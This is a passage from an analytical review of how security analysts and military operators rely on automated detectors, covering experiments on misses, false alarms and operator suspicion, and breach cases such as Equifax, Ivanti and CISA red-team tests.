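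Guidetti and colleagues reasonably take the contrast between the two trials as evidence that their task responds to workload. They also cite earlier experiments, originating in the US Air Force and lasting 40 to 50 minutes, in which people performed worse when signals were less conspicuous and events came faster. All of these tasks kept participants busy. An hour of signals every few seconds is weak evidence of how people cope with the different strain of a night shift with an empty queue. Of the explanations considered here, declining vigilance has the weakest support as a reason for missing attacks in a SOC, though it may well play a part.

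### Misses and false alarms affect trust differently

The operators in these experiments had fairly stable ideas about their aids. Errors can change those ideas, and the kind of error matters.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while they monitored a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 30-second trials, the gauge went outside its safe range and the students had to report a system failure. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

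Students whose alarm missed failures soon stopped relying on its silence but still complied when it sounded, which is the sensible response to an alarm of that kind. They caught 95% of the failures it missed, and their overall ability to detect failures did not differ significantly from that of students with no alarm. When the alarm sounded, they responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with a perfect alarm.

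False alarms harmed performance more broadly. Students in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, presumably because they were double-checking the gauge. They also followed the target less accurately than students with a perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues infer that they were watching the gauge unnecessarily, since silence always meant that nothing was wrong. With eight students or fewer in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the pattern agrees with earlier, less sensitive experiments by the same laboratory.

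One proposed explanation is that false alarms are hard to overlook, because the operator checks the alert and sees the error at once. After enough false alarms, the operator may decide that the whole system is error-prone and stop distinguishing false alarms from missed attacks.

In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer review this and later work and call the pattern an asymmetry, because only false alarms harm both responses. Their own experiment tested whether the asymmetry holds when people can give up points for a second look. They showed 72 students a blurred grid of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. An automated cue suggested an answer. Students gained 10 points for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 2 to look again for three seconds.

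Half the students heard that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. In the cancer version, students with a cue prone to false alarms often re-checked both its "target" and its "no target" readings, while those with a cue prone to misses re-checked mainly the "no target" readings. In the tissue version, students with the false-alarm-prone cue re-checked much less, and the asymmetry disappeared. Wiczorek and Meyer rightly advise caution, because the statistical test combining the story, the type of cue and the type of reading was not significant, so the full pattern is based on a comparison of averages.

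Averaged over all the conditions, students re-checked "no target" readings more than "target" readings. So did the students whose cue was equally trustworthy in both directions, whichever story they had heard. People can evidently be wary of silence, rather than complacent about it, when it is often wrong and a check carries only a small penalty. The "no target" readings were wrong 20% to 40% of the time, whereas the absence of an alert in the 10,000-host example was wrong about once in a thousand. Re-checking was also worthwhile. Leaving aside whatever a student saw in the first second, re-checking a reading with a 20% chance of error gained 4 points on average from corrected mistakes, against a penalty of 2 points for the check.

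### An undiscovered miss corrects nothing

Operators can only lower their trust after a miss if they find out about it. Dixon and colleagues told their students in advance which error to expect. After every trial, the screen flashed green for a correct response or red for a wrong one, so a student who overlooked a failure knew within half a minute. Even so, the researchers remark that people might not notice a miss until the end of the trial, "if at all".

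Skitka's flights were closer to security work in this respect. If nobody responded to a gauge in the red zone, it returned to a safe reading after ten seconds, leaving no sign on the screen that anything had happened. Her students let 41% of the aid's misses pass, compared with 5% for Dixon and colleagues' students. We can't attribute all of that difference to feedback, because Dixon and colleagues' alarm missed four failures in five, while Skitka's aid missed six events in a hundred. An experiment that varied only the feedback and kept the miss rate constant would isolate the effect of feedback. The game that Aggarwal and colleagues analysed, in which players learned the truth after every round, also suggests that feedback matters. Defenders whose detection system was right only 10% of the time learned to defend more often after a "no threat" reading than after a warning.

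An intruder who escapes notice gives the SOC no red flash. The consequences for trust are easy to calculate. Suppose a team judges its detector by the attacks it knows about, and that somebody eventually discovers a share *d* of the attacks the detector missed. If the detector's true sensitivity is *s*, the team will observe:

apparent sensitivity = *s* / [*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)]

The numerator is the share of all attacks that the detector caught. The denominator is that share plus the share of attacks that it missed but that were discovered later. The fraction therefore leaves out undiscovered misses.

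| True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity if the team discovers every miss | If it discovers half | If it discovers one in ten | If it discovers none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 94% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 46% | 81% | 100% |

If only one in ten missed attacks comes to light, a detector that catches fewer than a third of attacks appears to catch four-fifths of them. If none come to light, an excellent detector and a nearly useless one both appear to have perfect records. Analysts naturally judge the detector from their own experience, which doesn't include the undiscovered misses that would change their minds.

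The share of misses that a team discovers also depends on how much it checks. When analysts trust the detector and check it less often, they find fewer misses, so its record looks better and they trust it more. This loop ends only when news of a missed attack comes from outside, such as through a ransom demand or a call from the police. By then, the detector may have seemed to work for months.

Security teams see a detector's false alarms but rarely learn about the attacks it misses, so their experience suggests that it is too sensitive. That experience is a poor basis for setting an alert threshold.

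This bias does the most to preserve trust in a detector that has stopped working altogether. The detector produces no false alarms, so analysts don't feel the annoyance that led Dixon and colleagues' students to watch the gauge, and nobody discovers its misses without looking for them. A busy analyst may think somebody has tuned it properly.

### When is less checking a reasonable choice?

An operator who seldom checks is not necessarily making a mistake. Looking for attacks the detector hasn't flagged takes time away from alerts that may be real, and if the detector is good, that time is usually better spent on the alerts. In Skitka's study, the students who had an automated aid scored higher overall despite their omissions. Neville Moray objected that the word "complacency" blames the operator for the tool's failings. His objection applies with some force to anyone who infers complacency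 from a single missed attack, since even an operator who checked at exactly the best rate would miss some.

Researchers need to measure how often analysts check the raw records to tell whether they are saving effort reasonably or have become complacent. They can log how often an analyst opens the records, or track where she looks. Dixon and colleagues describe an earlier study of simulated drone flights that used eye tracking and found that frequent false alarms made pilots look more at the raw gauges. Researchers can then compare the observed rate of checking with the rate justified by the effort of checking and the risks of not checking.

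A change in risk makes it easier to tell whether an analyst skips checks out of habit or to make good use of her time. In the earlier example, examining a host was worthwhile when the risk of an intruder was above 0.25%. An analyst may reasonably skip quiet hosts when the risk is 0.11%, then start examining them when she learns that intruders have been disabling detectors and the risk is 0.49%. If she hears the same news and still skips them, habit is the better explanation.

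If Skitka's students had neglected the gauges to concentrate on the joystick, those with an aid should have followed the target more accurately than those without one. They were not significantly more accurate, and they reported as much effort and difficulty. This counts against the explanation that people check less to save attention for other tasks, although the group could have been too small to reveal a modest improvement.

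The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues is compatible with either account. People whose automated routine alternated between good and bad had more reason to monitor it than people whose routine was steadily good. Participants with a steadily poor routine provide a better test because they had every reason to check. If they relaxed too, economy of effort cannot be the explanation.

Wiczorek and Meyer's results are mild evidence against the view that people decide whether to check by calculation alone. Students lost 10 points for a wrong answer and 2 for a re-check whether the story was about cancer or tissue types, so a student trying to maximise points should have behaved the same way in both. They re-checked more when the story was about cancer. Outside the laboratory, paying more attention when lives seem to be at stake is a good habit, but it means that analysts may check less on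 quiet nights because those nights seldom feel dangerous.

People also misjudge a warning system's worth, even when they know the odds. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) measured how much participants would pay for warnings of differing quality about a harmful event whose probability they knew. Participants offered less for worse warnings, but the reduction was smaller than theory predicts, and neither their attitudes to risk nor their skill at Bayesian updating fully explained the shortfall. They made too little allowance for the cost of misses when the event was likely, and for the cost of false alarms when it was unlikely, as an intrusion on any one computer is. The results therefore don't show that people generally neglect misses.

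The defence of light checking also depends on the operator having roughly the right figures. Suppose that, in the earlier example where intruders control 1% of hosts and 5% of clean hosts set off an alert, the detector's true sensitivity is 60%. If the team discovers one miss in ten, its records will show a sensitivity of 94%. An analyst using that figure will put the risk that a host with no alert is compromised below 0.1% and decide, correctly by her own figures, that a $500 examination isn't worth it. The actual risk is 0.42%, and the examination would have been worth about $850.

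## What do operators do in experiments when the detector misses an attack?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were watching for faults, and nobody was trying to deceive them. An operator under attack is in a harder position, because the intruder may have both caused the trouble and stopped the system from reporting it. Researchers have seldom studied this situation. *The Role of Human Operators' Suspicion in the Detection of Cyber Attacks* (2015) noted how little empirical work existed on human operators during breaches, and the experiments that come closest are small.

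### Thirty-two officers and a Sentinel

The most direct test, reported in *Operator Suspicion and Human-Machine Team Performance under Mission Scenarios* (Gay, Horowitz and colleagues, 2019), involved 32 US Air Force officers on eight missions with an unmanned ground vehicle. Each officer had a Sentinel, a separate, specially protected monitor that looks for illogical behaviour in a physical system. *System-Aware Cybersecurity*, a 2016 presentation by Beling, Horowitz and colleagues on the project behind the experiment, gives the example of a drone whose navigation waypoint changes without the drone receiving a message to change it. A Sentinel can raise an alert about this without recognising the attack, because a change that nobody ordered is suspicious whatever caused it.

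According to the presentation, the experiment emulated a remote-controlled truck, and the missions ranged from training in the United States to a conflict in the Middle East. Attackers interfered with only some missions. The Sentinel could be right, miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The researchers measured how uncertain and suspicious the officers felt, whether they thought somebody meant harm, their workload and how serious the consequences seemed. They judged performance by how desirable each decision was and how long it took.

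Gay and colleagues classed 21.9% of the responses to attacks the Sentinel missed as overreliance and 17.2% as less desirable. They classed 95.3% of the responses to its false alarms as highly desirable. These percentages fit 14, 11 and 61 responses out of 64, which would mean that each officer flew two missions with a missed attack and two with a false alarm.

If no response fell into both poorer categories, 39 of the 64 responses to a missed attack (61%) were good. So the officers coped with most misses, but they handled false alarms much better. A false alarm gives an officer a reason to check the vehicle immediately, and she can carry on if she finds nothing wrong, whereas after a miss she has to realise for herself that there is something to look for.

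The 21.9% is a rough figure. Even if all 64 responses were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 33%, and they were not independent, since each officer gave two. The 14 cases might come from seven officers who relied on the Sentinel both times or from 14 who did so once. An air force could retrain or reassign seven officers, but an occasional lapse by nearly half the officers calls for a change to the equipment or the procedure.

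Whether the officer's inaction counts as overreliance depends on what she could see of the vehicle and on how often the Sentinel had been wrong. A researcher who knows that an attack took place can easily see inaction as a mistake, even when the officer had good reason to trust the Sentinel.

### Suspicion without an alert

Gay and colleagues used suspicion theory to explain when officers intervene. Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014) developed the theory in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* for people working with automation and information technology. They define a suspicious person as someone who is simultaneously uncertain about some information, thinking that somebody may mean harm, and actively thinking about what is going on. "State-level" means that the suspicion is a temporary condition, not a personality trait.

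Bobko and colleagues regard suspicion as related to trust and distrust but distinct from both. An officer may generally trust the Sentinel and still suspect on a given day that somebody is interfering with her truck. An officer who blames an odd reading on a worn sensor is uncertain but not suspicious. If the real cause is an attack, she may ignore the reading and drive on, leaving the attacker in control.

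The theory relies on people's reports of their own state of mind. A companion paper, *The Construct of Suspicion and How It Can Benefit Theories and Models* (2014), offered an initial questionnaire for measuring suspicion. But asking people whether they suspect malicious intent may lead them to suspect it. By the second or third mission, the officers must have known what the experiment was about, so they were probably warier than a crew on an ordinary day.

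Gay, Horowitz and colleagues (2017) reported in *Operator Suspicion and Decision Responses to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Ground Vehicle Systems* that the Sentinel's alerts alone did not make operators suspicious. An alert prompted operators to search more widely for information, and depending on the situation, that search could lead to suspicion. In the 2019 paper, suspicion likewise increased when an attack and an alert came together, but not when there was only an alert. A designer would want people to treat warnings this way, and it helps to explain why the officers dealt so well with false alarms.

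More surprisingly, when the Sentinel missed an attack, the officers became more suspicious, looked for more information and took longer to respond. Their decisions also varied widely. They evidently still relied partly on their own judgement, and the attacks must have left signs that they could notice without the Sentinel's help.

Those signs limit how far the result applies to a security operations centre. A truck driver is already paying attention to the truck, so an attack that makes it misbehave disrupts her task, whereas the hospital intruder did not disrupt anything the analyst was doing.

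The 2017 and 2019 papers appear to analyse the same experiment, so they probably shouldn't count as separate evidence. In a 2016 presentation, Beling and colleagues had already described 32 airmen and eight scenarios, the same numbers as in the 2019 paper.

### Suspicious officers performed worse

Suspicious operators generally did not make better decisions. Gay and colleagues found that greater suspicion in an officer was significantly associated with worse joint performance by the officer and Sentinel, in both the desirability of the decision and the time it took. In early findings, Beling and colleagues also associated greater suspicion with more false alarms, more missed attacks and slower responses.

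Gay's 2017 dissertation, *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems*, reports a negative correlation between suspicion and response time, which would ordinarily mean that more suspicious officers responded faster. The presentation and the 2019 paper both report slower responses, so the dissertation may use a time score in which a higher number means a faster response.

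A mission with a missed attack is confusing, because the vehicle behaves abnormally while the Sentinel gives no alert. That confusion could make officers more suspicious and also make their decisions worse, even if suspicion itself does no harm. So the link between suspicion and worse decisions doesn't show that an air force should want less suspicious operators. To find out whether suspicion does harm, researchers would have to compare more and less suspicious officers on the same mission.

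The scoring may also explain some of the relationship. Because response time is part of the performance measure, an officer who stops to gather information loses marks even if she then makes the right decision. Penalising delay is reasonable for a moving vehicle, which an attacker can drive into a ditch in seconds. In a SOC, a delay of that length usually matters much less. The hospital's intruder had been inside for six days, and the analyst could have spent twenty minutes on the file server's log and lost little except progress on her report.

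Beling and colleagues ask whether operators should be more or less suspicious. Suspicion is useful if an operator can quickly check whether an attack is happening. Otherwise, she can only hesitate while the attack continues.

### How would an operator know that the Sentinel is not under attack?

Before the truck experiment, the project team had worked with drone operators at Creech Air Force Base, who received information from a Sentinel during cyber attacks. The operators preferred to keep a person involved in the decision. They also raised problems that the team had not anticipated. They weren't sure how to respond to an attack, and they wanted to be able to reach a cyber expert during one. They asked about aircraft in the hangar that crews were preparing for later missions, and how they would know that the Sentinel itself was not under attack.

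This last question matters because the answer changes what the operator should believe next. If the Sentinel merely overlooked one attack, the absence of an alert on the next mission is still some evidence of safety. But if an attacker controls the Sentinel, the absence of an alert is no evidence of safety until somebody repairs the system, and any alerts it does raise may be false.

Beling and colleagues mention truck missions with missed attacks and false alarms, but none in which an attacker had taken over the Sentinel, so their experiment does not show how operators would respond to a takeover. Engineers can make a takeover harder, for example by running the Sentinel on a separate computer. But an operator who has heard that the Sentinel is well protected may trust it even more when it raises no alert, which would make the consequences worse if the protection failed.

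Kim, Horowitz and colleagues (2018) also conclude, in *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems*, that operators need preparation. They report that without dedicated orientation, operators do not respond in time and cannot reliably choose how to recover, even when the Sentinel has detected the attack. They attribute this to unfamiliarity with cyber attacks, the recovery technology, and an adversary's ability to react to a recovery almost immediately. Alshammari's (2019) thesis on military unmanned vehicles, *Trust and Suspicion as a Function of Cyber Security*, likewise concludes from an experiment, interviews and earlier research that operators need training.

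The content of that training probably matters a lot. Skitka's lesson about omission errors did not significantly change how many of these errors people made. But warning people that they may overlook something is different from showing them how their own vehicle behaves under attack and letting them practise recovering.

### When doing nothing is the right response

In the truck experiment, the researchers decided which responses were desirable. In the attacker-and-defender game described earlier, anyone can calculate from the scoring system when inaction is a mistake. Dutt and colleagues ran the game in 2016, and Aggarwal and colleagues later reanalysed it.

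A defender lost 15 points for an unopposed attack and 5 for a needless defence, but gained 5 for opposing a real attack. The attacker gained 10 points from an unopposed attack and lost 5 from an opposed one. If neither player acted, both scored 0. Some pairs played without a detector, and others had one that was right in 10%, 50% or 90% of rounds.

Let *q* be the chance of an attack, given everything the defender knows. The average result of each choice is then:

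defending = 5*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 5

not defending = −15*q*

Defending is the better choice when 10*q* − 5 is greater than −15*q*, which is when *q* is above 20%.

A "no threat" reading lowers *q*. If attackers attack in a share *p* of the rounds and the detector is right 90% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the chance of an attack after such a reading:

*q* = 0.1*p* / [0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)]

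The chance of an attack after a "no threat" reading stays below 20% unless *p* is above about 69%. So a defender should do nothing after that reading unless the opponent attacks very often. For example, if attacks come in 30% of rounds, the chance of an attack after a "no threat" reading is 4.5%. Doing nothing then loses an average of 0.7 points, compared with 4.5 for defending.

The table compares the players' behaviour with two standards. The first is the attack rate above which defending is worthwhile after a "no threat" reading. The second is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

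| Detector | Pairs | Rounds in which players defended | Rounds defended in equilibrium | Attack rate above which defending pays after "no threat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 63% | 67% | 20% (no reading) |
| 50% accurate | 29 | 60% | 67% | 20% |
| 10% accurate | 25 | 46% | 9% | 3% |
| 90% accurate | 26 | 29% | 9% | 69% |

The players' 29% average is about how often people would defend if they used a good detector sensibly, so the fall from 63% need not mean that an accurate detector makes people careless. A defender who always followed a 90% accurate detector would defend in 26% of rounds if attackers attacked in 20% of them, and in 34% if they attacked in 30%. The players' figure lies between these two. Because it is an average, some players may still have relied on the detector too much and others too little.

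Defenders defended too often by the equilibrium standard. In equilibrium, an accurate detector deters attackers, who attack in only 3% of rounds, so defenders rarely need to defend. But the attackers in the experiment attacked about as often whatever the detector's accuracy, so defenders had good reason to defend more than the equilibrium requires.

The results for the 10% accurate detector are better evidence that players failed to use information. A detector that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten, provided the defender does the opposite of what it indicates. Players learned to do this, but apparently only in part. They defended in 46% of all rounds, compared with 29% for players with the 90% accurate detector, although the two groups faced attacks about equally often.

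Aggarwal and colleagues then ran a new version with 136 people recruited online and made the detector available in only half the rounds. Players again defended less with a 90% accurate detector than with a 50% accurate one, but this time those with a 10% accurate detector defended about as often as those with a 50% accurate one. People may find it harder to work out that a detector is systematically wrong when they see its readings less often.

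They also built a computer model of the players, which favours whichever action has had better results in the rounds stored in its memory. When they fitted the model to the original game, recent rounds dominated the simulated memory of defenders with a 50% or 90% accurate detector. Relying on recent experience would be dangerous in a SOC, where the recent past nearly always looks uneventful. But the model predicted the new players' behaviour accurately only for the 50% accurate detector, so it is weak evidence about how people think.

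The 69% threshold applies only to this game's scoring, in which opposing an attack saves 20 points and a needless defence loses 5. For security teams, the loss prevented is often much larger relative to the price of a check. In the earlier example, a $500 check that could prevent a $200,000 loss was worthwhile above a risk of 0.25%. With those figures and the same 90% accurate detector, a team that received no alert would be justified in doing nothing only if intruders controlled less than about 2.2% of the hosts. A defence rate of 29% that is sensible in the game could therefore be reckless on a badly infected network.

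### More false alarms, but no clear loss of sensitivity

False alarms are the usual explanation for why analysts overlook attacks. Roden and Layman (2023) tested how false alarms affect triage in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*. They recruited 52 people through the University of North Carolina Wilmington's computing mailing lists, security courses and IT security office, and excluded one who failed an attention check. Participants played junior analysts who had to escalate an alert to a senior colleague or dismiss it.

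Every alert was for "impossible travel", in which a user logs in from one city and then from another sooner than they could have travelled there. One alert showed log-ins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart. Innocent causes included mobile devices and virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be somewhere else. Participants had a guide with typical travel times and advice on judging the evidence. Nobody told them how reliable the detector was or whether their decisions were right. Real security work is more like this than like the game, which gave feedback after every round.

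Of the 50 alerts that counted, 25 were real for one group and 7 for the other, so the false-alarm rates were 50% and 86%. The false-alarm rate here is the share of alerts that were false, not the share of harmless events that triggered an alert. In the table, sensitivity is the share of real alerts that a participant escalated, and precision is the share of escalated alerts that were real.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
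|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity | 83% | 86% |
| Median precision | 80% | 33% |
| Median time on the task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Average share of correct decisions | 75% | 76% |

The group with more false alarms took 40% longer. Its precision was also 47 percentage points lower, which Roden and Layman describe as 47% lower. The relative difference was 59%.

Most of the fall in precision comes from the smaller share of real alerts. If half the alerts are real, a participant who escalates 83% of them with a precision of 80% must also be escalating about 21% of the false ones. If the same person then receives 7 real alerts and 43 false ones, she will escalate about 6 of the real ones and 9 of the false ones. Her precision drops to 39% although her judgement is no worse. The observed median was 33% and the mean 42%, so a change in behaviour can explain little of the fall. The nearly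 identical shares of correct decisions also support this.

The difference in time is harder to dismiss. Participants averaged 21.4 seconds per alert when there were many false alarms and 15.6 seconds when there were fewer. Roden and Layman suggest that people working with an unreliable system put more effort into verifying its alerts, or that the group with only seven real alerts saw too few to learn what one looked like. At these speeds, 1,000 alerts would take about an hour and a half longer with many false alarms, time that SOC analysts might otherwise spend on threat hunting.

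Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Average sensitivity was 78% in the group with fewer false alarms and 69% in the other, though the medians were close. There were only seven real alerts to find, so each one a participant dismissed lowered her sensitivity by 14 percentage points. Roden and Layman suggest that a clear loss may appear only when real alerts are as rare as 1%, the level at which Sawyer and Hancock found such a loss in email.

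An earlier version of the experiment, reported in Roden's master's thesis, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), had a more hopeful result. It compared false-alarm rates of 50% and 96% among 51 participants. Sensitivity was around 90% at the lower rate and close to 100% at the higher one. Roden argues that analysts may grow comfortable with frequent false alarms, because seeing so much normal activity makes abnormal activity stand out. But at a 96% false-alarm rate, only one alert in 25 is real, so the near-perfect score depends on very few cases. Roden also designed one alert, which every participant saw, to be an obvious case for escalation.

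Neither version of the experiment tested what happens when the detector misses an attack. Every item on a participant's list was an alert, so she could miss an attack only by dismissing a real alert, which is a failure of compliance. The results are therefore not direct evidence of how much operators rely on the detector when it raises no alert. They do suggest that a SOC can't assume its analysts will catch more attacks if it cuts false alarms.

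### Experiments make silence wrong far too often

Researchers need many misses to measure how operators respond to them, so the detectors in their experiments fail more often than real ones appear to. Kim and colleagues planned an extreme case for a follow-up experiment with drones. Of its 12 scenarios, three have an attack with an alert, three an attack without one, three a false alarm, and three neither an attack nor an alert. An attack is equally likely whether or not the Sentinel raises an alert, so operators can't tell from its alerts or its silence whether an attack is happening.

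That balance lets researchers separate the effect of an attack from the effect of an alert. It also means a pilot who noticed the balance would be right to ignore the Sentinel altogether. If the eight truck missions had the same balance, the officers who relied on the Sentinel's silence trusted it more than its performance justified, but they could not have known this on their first mission.

The drone plan is closer to a SOC in another way, because an attacker who sends the drone off course may also interfere with the pilot's display to hide the change. If the Sentinel also gave no alert, the pilot would have almost as little to react to as the hospital analyst, so whether she looked further would depend on habit and training.

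An experiment with a realistic miss rate would have to be very large. On the 10,000-host network described earlier, when the detector gave no alert, it was wrong about once in a thousand times. To collect 64 missed attacks at that rate, Gay and colleagues would have needed about 64,000 missions without an alert, or 2,000 for each officer.

The officers knew that attacks were possible, encountered them within a few missions and could see signs of trouble. They still overrelied on the Sentinel in about a fifth of their responses to missed attacks. A SOC analyst seldom has any of these advantages, so she probably overlooks a larger share of the attacks her detector misses. Fewer of those omissions would count as overreliance, though, because there is usually no attack when her detector raises no alert.

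## What has happened when organisations trusted defences that had failed?

Published cases of missed attacks are a biased sample because they exclude intrusions that nobody ever discovered. But they show how long an attack can continue without an alert and what people do in the meantime.

### Equifax: a device that could not read the traffic

The US Government Accountability Office's *Data Protection* (2018) lists detection among the four major factors that let attackers succeed in the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax. Equifax had installed a device to inspect network traffic for malicious activity. The intruders remained hidden for nearly three months, according to eSecurity Planet's *Equifax One Year Later*, while they searched the company's databases and copied personal data.

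The device could not have caught the intruders, because their traffic was encrypted and a digital certificate that the device needed to inspect such traffic had expired. According to a passage from GAO's report quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee found that Equifax had failed to renew it for 19 months. Counting to different dates doesn't fully explain the gap, since adding the nearly three months of intrusion to GAO's figure gives only about 13 months. On either figure, the device already could not inspect encrypted traffic when the intruders arrived, so they had no need to disable it.

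The device may also have appeared to be working. The fault let encrypted traffic through uninspected, but the device could presumably still inspect the rest and raise an occasional alert. A partial failure like this is harder to notice than a complete one because some of the usual false alarms continue.

Nobody renewed the certificate during those months. The committee counted more than 300 expired certificates at Equifax, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. Poor certificate management alone could therefore have stopped many monitors from working at once, a common-cause failure.

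The theft did leave other evidence. The Shostack blog notes that encryption hides a connection's content but not its existence, and raises the question of whether the consumer dispute database normally connected to the other databases that the intruders searched. Someone who knew the usual pattern could have noticed the extra connections without reading the traffic.

A network administrator found the fault in July 2017 during routine checks of how Equifax's systems were running and configured, according to an article reposted on the mailing list BreachExchange. After Equifax updated the certificate, it detected the malicious activity. The device could already recognise this attack, so buying a more sensitive one would not have helped.

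By then the intruders had run about 9,000 database queries and obtained personal information on at least 145.5 million people. These accounts give much more evidence of poor maintenance than of anyone's trust in the device. But the effect was the same as overreliance, because the company carried on as normal without evidence that its traffic was clean.

### Ivanti: a check that intruders could deceive

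Equifax's device failed by accident, but intruders who broke into Ivanti gateways in late 2023 and early 2024 deliberately made the tool meant to detect them give false results.

These gateways let staff connect to an organisation's network from outside. Ivanti supplies internal and external versions of an Integrity Checker Tool, which looks for files that don't match what should be on the device. Organisations that suspected a break-in ran the checker, and on some compromised gateways it found no mismatches.

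On 29 February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a warning titled *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure* with the FBI and agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. Investigators had found web shells, hidden programs that let an intruder control a server remotely, on devices that both versions of Ivanti's integrity checker had passed. Some intruders had also covered their tracks and returned the device to an apparently clean state.

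Organisations that got a clean result had a reason to leave their gateways running. Meanwhile, intruders collected passwords stored on the gateways and used them to move further into the network. In some cases they took over the whole domain, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and permissions.

The first sign of trouble came from outside the device, when the security company Volexity noticed suspicious movement between machines on the network of a customer it was monitoring in early December 2023. CISA's investigators later examined the memory and disks of compromised gateways, alongside the checker's results, and found the malicious files. They then reproduced the problem in a laboratory with a virtual gateway and concluded that an intruder might be able to keep full control even after the owner had reset the device to factory settings.

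An owner could not easily make the same examination. CISA notes that the manufacturer manages these devices and that their contents may be encrypted, which limits the evidence an organisation can collect from them. It advised owners who could not get into a gateway to look for signs of the intruder on neighbouring machines. Many gateway owners could not tell from the device itself whether it was under attack, the same problem the drone operators at Creech Air Force Base had raised about the Sentinel.

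CISA's findings concerned the internal version of the checker and the previous external one, and it still recommended running the latest external version. This is consistent with the evidence, because a mismatch is still a good reason to investigate, even though a clean result is less reliable when an intruder can hide mismatches.

Even accurate results from the checker would have covered less than its users wanted to know, because it examines a device only as it is now. CISA warned that a scan does not reliably show whether somebody compromised the device earlier. An intruder who had copied the passwords and left could use them to log back in. CISA wrote that relying on the scans could produce a "false sense of security" and advised organisations to assume that passwords stored on affected gateways were probably compromised.

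### Too much weight on one layer

A defence can also fail to raise an alert because it covers too little. CISA runs tests in which a red team, a group of specialists imitating attackers, breaks into an organisation at its request. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in 2024, describes a test that lasted about three months at an unnamed US critical infrastructure organisation.

The organisation's EDR software detected only a few of the red team's hostile programs. It helped stop the first phishing attempt, but the defenders neither read nor responded to its alert. Some older machines had no EDR, and the red team stayed on them undetected for the rest of the test. About two weeks after getting in, the red team controlled a server that manages accounts across the Windows network.

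The defenders did better on their Linux servers. NetFlow data, which record the connections between machines, helped them trace the red team's movements. They also noticed somebody using a powerful log-in key at odd hours and for unusually long sessions. Over several weeks they cut the team's access down to four machines.

This success is good evidence that people can find intruders the EDR has missed, but weaker evidence that they will go looking unprompted. The hunt began after CISA told the organisation, during the test, about a serious vulnerability the red team had used on the way in, so that the organisation could fix it. The tip was not enough on its own, since the same organisation largely failed to spot the team on its Windows machines. CISA attributes that failure to poor management of accounts and identities, including a lack of monitoring for unusual activity.

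One part of the test came close to a controlled experiment on silent failure. The red team created new accounts and gave them the highest administrative rights. The organisation had an alert for this, but somebody had disabled it, so no alert appeared. The red team's contacts inside the organisation discovered the problem, and the organisation switched the alert back on. When the team repeated the action, the alert appeared on the dashboard.

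Management had a similar problem with a different defence. The security team had warned about outdated software on a web server, and management had accepted the risk. After an outside tester broke in through the server, the organisation put a firewall in front of it, but only in monitoring mode, so the firewall recorded suspicious traffic without blocking any. A manager who knew only that the server had a firewall could easily have believed the problem was under control.

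The red team also ran harmless imitation ransomware on several workstations. Two of the nine affected users reported it. Five probably restarted their computers, and one kept closing the program and carried on working. The two reports were enough for security staff to identify every affected machine. If each user independently had a two-in-nine chance of reporting an attack, at least one of the nine would report it about 90% of the time. A group can therefore be useful for detecting attacks even if most of its members are unreliable, provided the attack is visible and they don't all leave the report to somebody else.

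CISA concluded that the organisation relied too heavily on EDR and lacked protection at the network level. This is overreliance in how an organisation designs and pays for its defences, which may have little to do with how much an analyst trusts what her screen shows. An analyst without network monitoring or any other record to examine cannot compensate by being more sceptical of the EDR. CISA describes no lasting harm from the test, but a real intrusion would have forced the organisation to shut down a critical server and interrupt hundreds of other systems.

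### Two organisations, similar attacks, different results

Two red-team tests that CISA ran at the same time come closer to a fair comparison. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack*, summarises the agency's advisory of 25 August 2026. The red team used similar methods against Organisation A, which belonged to the government sector, and Organisation B, a water utility.

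At Organisation A, security staff received low- and medium-severity alerts from their EDR software but did not respond to them. They also received thousands of false alarms about normal business activity, many rated more severe. Meanwhile, the red team took full control of the domain and reached sensitive business systems and cloud services.

One of the real alerts concerned a server used to manage other computers. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a website on regulatory compliance, staff discussed the alert in chat, could not work out who owned the server or what it was for, and closed the alert as a false positive.

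The red team then read the SOC analysts' email, took screenshots of their workstations and recorded what they typed, to see whether anyone had noticed the intrusion. Nobody had, and Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, writes that the organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it afterwards. If the analysts had become suspicious, they would probably have discussed it in the messages the red team was reading. A real intruder could then have paused its activity or started destroying evidence before the defenders acted.

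At Organisation B, three employees clicked on a malicious link. The SOC examined the resulting alerts and isolated the three workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. That cut the red team off, so people at the utility who knew about the test gave the team access to another machine. From there it eventually took over the domain too, but the defenders caught it again when it reached a machine on the edge of the network that controls the utility's equipment. The defenders also blocked a compromised cloud account that the team was using, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

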